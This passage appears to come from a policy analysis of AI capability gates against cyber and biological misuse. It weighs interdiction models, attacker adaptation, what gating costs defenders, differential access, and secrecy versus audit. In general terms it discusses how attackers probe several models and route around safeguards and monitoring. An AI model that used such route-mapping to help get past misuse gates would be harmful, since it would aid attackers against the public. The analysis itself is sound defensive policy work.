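Suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, he chooses B. Otherwise he tries A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Splitting the defences then saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. Splitting has a larger advantage if he can investigate both attacks.

| What the terrorist can find out | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender splits its resources |
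|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies cannot calculate a single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means splitting. But if the terrorist cannot find out anything useful, splitting leads to twice as many expected deaths.

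Ezell's side also suggested that intelligence analysts could account for terrorists' knowledge when they assess probabilities. In a separate reply, Brown and Cox argue that this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things that the analysts do not. Which side is right therefore depends largely on how much attackers can learn that defenders can't. With AI gates, attackers can learn a lot by sending requests to several companies' models, and no single company sees all the results.

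This objection applies to SaferAI's models, although their probabilities are not completely fixed. The estimated number of attackers and their chances of success change with the AI's abilities, but attackers don't switch to another scenario when a gate makes theirs harder. Suppose 100 criminals use a method that succeeds 40% of the time, and another method would succeed 30% of the time. A gate reduces the first method's success rate to 10%. A model without switching predicts that successful attacks will fall from 40 to 10. If all the criminals switch, successful attacks will fall only to 30, so the model overstates the gate's benefit by a factor of three.

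Murray and colleagues acknowledge that criminals adapt, citing a ransomware group that used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly only steals them. They expect that analysts will have to keep updating their models and replacing old ones. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also emphasise updating in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They consider the AI industry's current thresholds weakly connected to evidence and propose Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events through conditional probabilities and can take in new evidence as it arrives. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. But an update to any of these models, like an update to Google DeepMind's basket of attacks, would come only after attackers had changed their methods.

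Expert probabilities make most sense for things the attacker does not control, such as whether an exploit will work on a particular system. An interdiction model could use them for those and then calculate which route the attacker would choose. That answers much of Brown and Cox's objection, but Ezell and colleagues still have a point, because someone has to estimate what attackers want and know. Phishing and routine fraud are frequent enough that analysts would soon find out whether those estimates were wrong. For biological weapons, analysts would probably have to follow Brown and Cox and look for gates that do reasonably well under several quite different assumptions.

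### What gating costs security professionals and researchers

The loss of legitimate use would serve as the budget in an interdiction model, but few useful figures exist for it. Anthropic's report that its filters affected under 5% of sessions and SecureBio's tests with harmless biology prompts both show how often gates intervene, but not what users lost, which could be anything from a minute's inconvenience to a serious flaw left unpatched. Some people will also stop asking once they expect a refusal, so a developer's logs will understate the loss. A developer could learn more by introducing a new gate for a random half of its vetted users and comparing how much work the two halves finish.

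SaferAI's risk models, described above, contain no detailed account of how defenders would use AI, and Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero in theirs. When they instead assumed that AI helps defenders prevent 75% of the added harm from simple, high-volume crime, their estimate of total added harm fell from $67.9 billion to about $30.7 billion. The benefit to defenders could therefore be as large as the remaining harm, and a gate that also stopped defenders from using the capability would lose some of that benefit.

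Differential access is meant to avoid this loss by giving defenders capabilities that attackers cannot easily get. Its proponents argue that developers usually consider only how people could misuse a capability, not which defenders could use it safely. When developers refuse access, a determined attacker can turn to an open-weight model or steal a better one, and some states can build their own, so defenders who follow the rules may face attackers with better tools. Under the proposal, developers would promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and give the most dangerous only to a select few. They would choose recipients according to how securely they can use a capability and how many other people depend on them. A software supplier would rank high on the second criterion because its fixes protect all its customers.

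Suppose a capability would prevent 100 units of harm a year in defenders' hands and cause 60 in attackers'. Releasing it to everyone gives a net benefit of 40, and withholding it from everyone gives zero. If vetted organisations account for 70 of the 100 units, and vetting stops nine tenths of the misuse, restricted access gives 70 − 6, or 64. But if vetted organisations account for only 30 units, restricted access gives 24, and general release is better. The case for restricted access therefore depends on how much of the defensive benefit comes from vetted organisations, as well as on how well vetting works.

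Vetting could easily miss many of those people. Hospitals, schools and small businesses are frequent victims of cyberattacks, but they often lack the staff to use advanced tools or meet a developer's security requirements. One suggestion is for a trusted operator to keep the most capable system to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. Small organisations would get some of the benefit without direct access, although somebody would have to pay for the tests and fix any flaws they revealed.

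In biology the benefits are more spread out, since a researcher's work on a vaccine or drug may help people who have never heard of the AI model. These benefits also take years to appear, so a developer can hardly measure them before deciding on a gate. Vetting has a further weakness here, because it can confirm that someone is a trained scientist at a real institution but gives little evidence of a project's purpose.

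An interdiction model could represent differential access by treating each pairing of a capability with a user group as a separate possible cut. Ten capabilities and three groups would give 30 possible cuts. A computer could handle that many, but the analyst would need to estimate how much legitimate use each cut would block and how much misuse it would prevent. An attacker whom the developer excludes from one group may also try to get into another, so the groups would not be independent.

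### Secrecy and checking

A complete set of these inputs would be sensitive, because it would show where attacks are easiest and which routes the gates leave open. Keeping the gates secret may achieve little. Users soon discover most of them, and in the weapons-project model of Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, knowing about the cuts shortened the state's delay by only 8 of 96 weeks. But a map of the routes could save an attacker the work of exploring them.

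Brown and Cox's example shows roughly how much such knowledge helps an attacker. A terrorist who knows only the general odds chooses attack B and succeeds 60% of the time. If he can find out whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, he succeeds 72% of the time. Brown and Cox suggest that better information can also reduce the threat, since a terrorist who can check both attacks will give up 28% of the time. However, he gives up only when both attacks would have failed, so his chance of success is still 72%. Publishing evidence that every route is difficult might deter attackers, but publishing a map that includes an easy route would help them.

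A published ranking can also change which attack an attacker chooses. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. That leaves the third, so the ranking would mislead the defender. Another attacker, who knows little, might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, in which case the ranking would create the threat they predicted.

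But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Murray and colleagues publish specific numbers, despite their doubts about them, so that other experts can identify exactly where they disagree. Outside reviewers found errors serious enough to corrupt the results of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. Anterola and colleagues complain that AI companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. The data needed to replace their assumed multipliers are risky to publish because they would also help attackers. For example, a company that reveals how often people get past its monitoring also reveals roughly how many attempts an attacker will need.

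Independent review under controlled access is one compromise. The National Research Council published its criticisms of the bioterrorism assessment, but DHS first received the report for a formal security review, as it explains in a technical response to a draft (DHS 2008). AI developers could similarly give auditors their misuse records, test results and maps of attack routes, and let them publish their conclusions about the method. The public would have to trust the auditors, and clear rules would have to limit what the developer could remove from their report. Otherwise, it might remove embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones.

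A developer could publish much of an interdiction model without revealing real weaknesses. Outsiders could check the code on an invented network, examine how the experts made their estimates, and see how often the recommended gates changed when the inputs varied. But they could not tell whether the real map had left out a route. Some of the reviewers who see the map would need to know how attackers work to find such omissions, and in biology very few people have both that expertise and permission to see the data.
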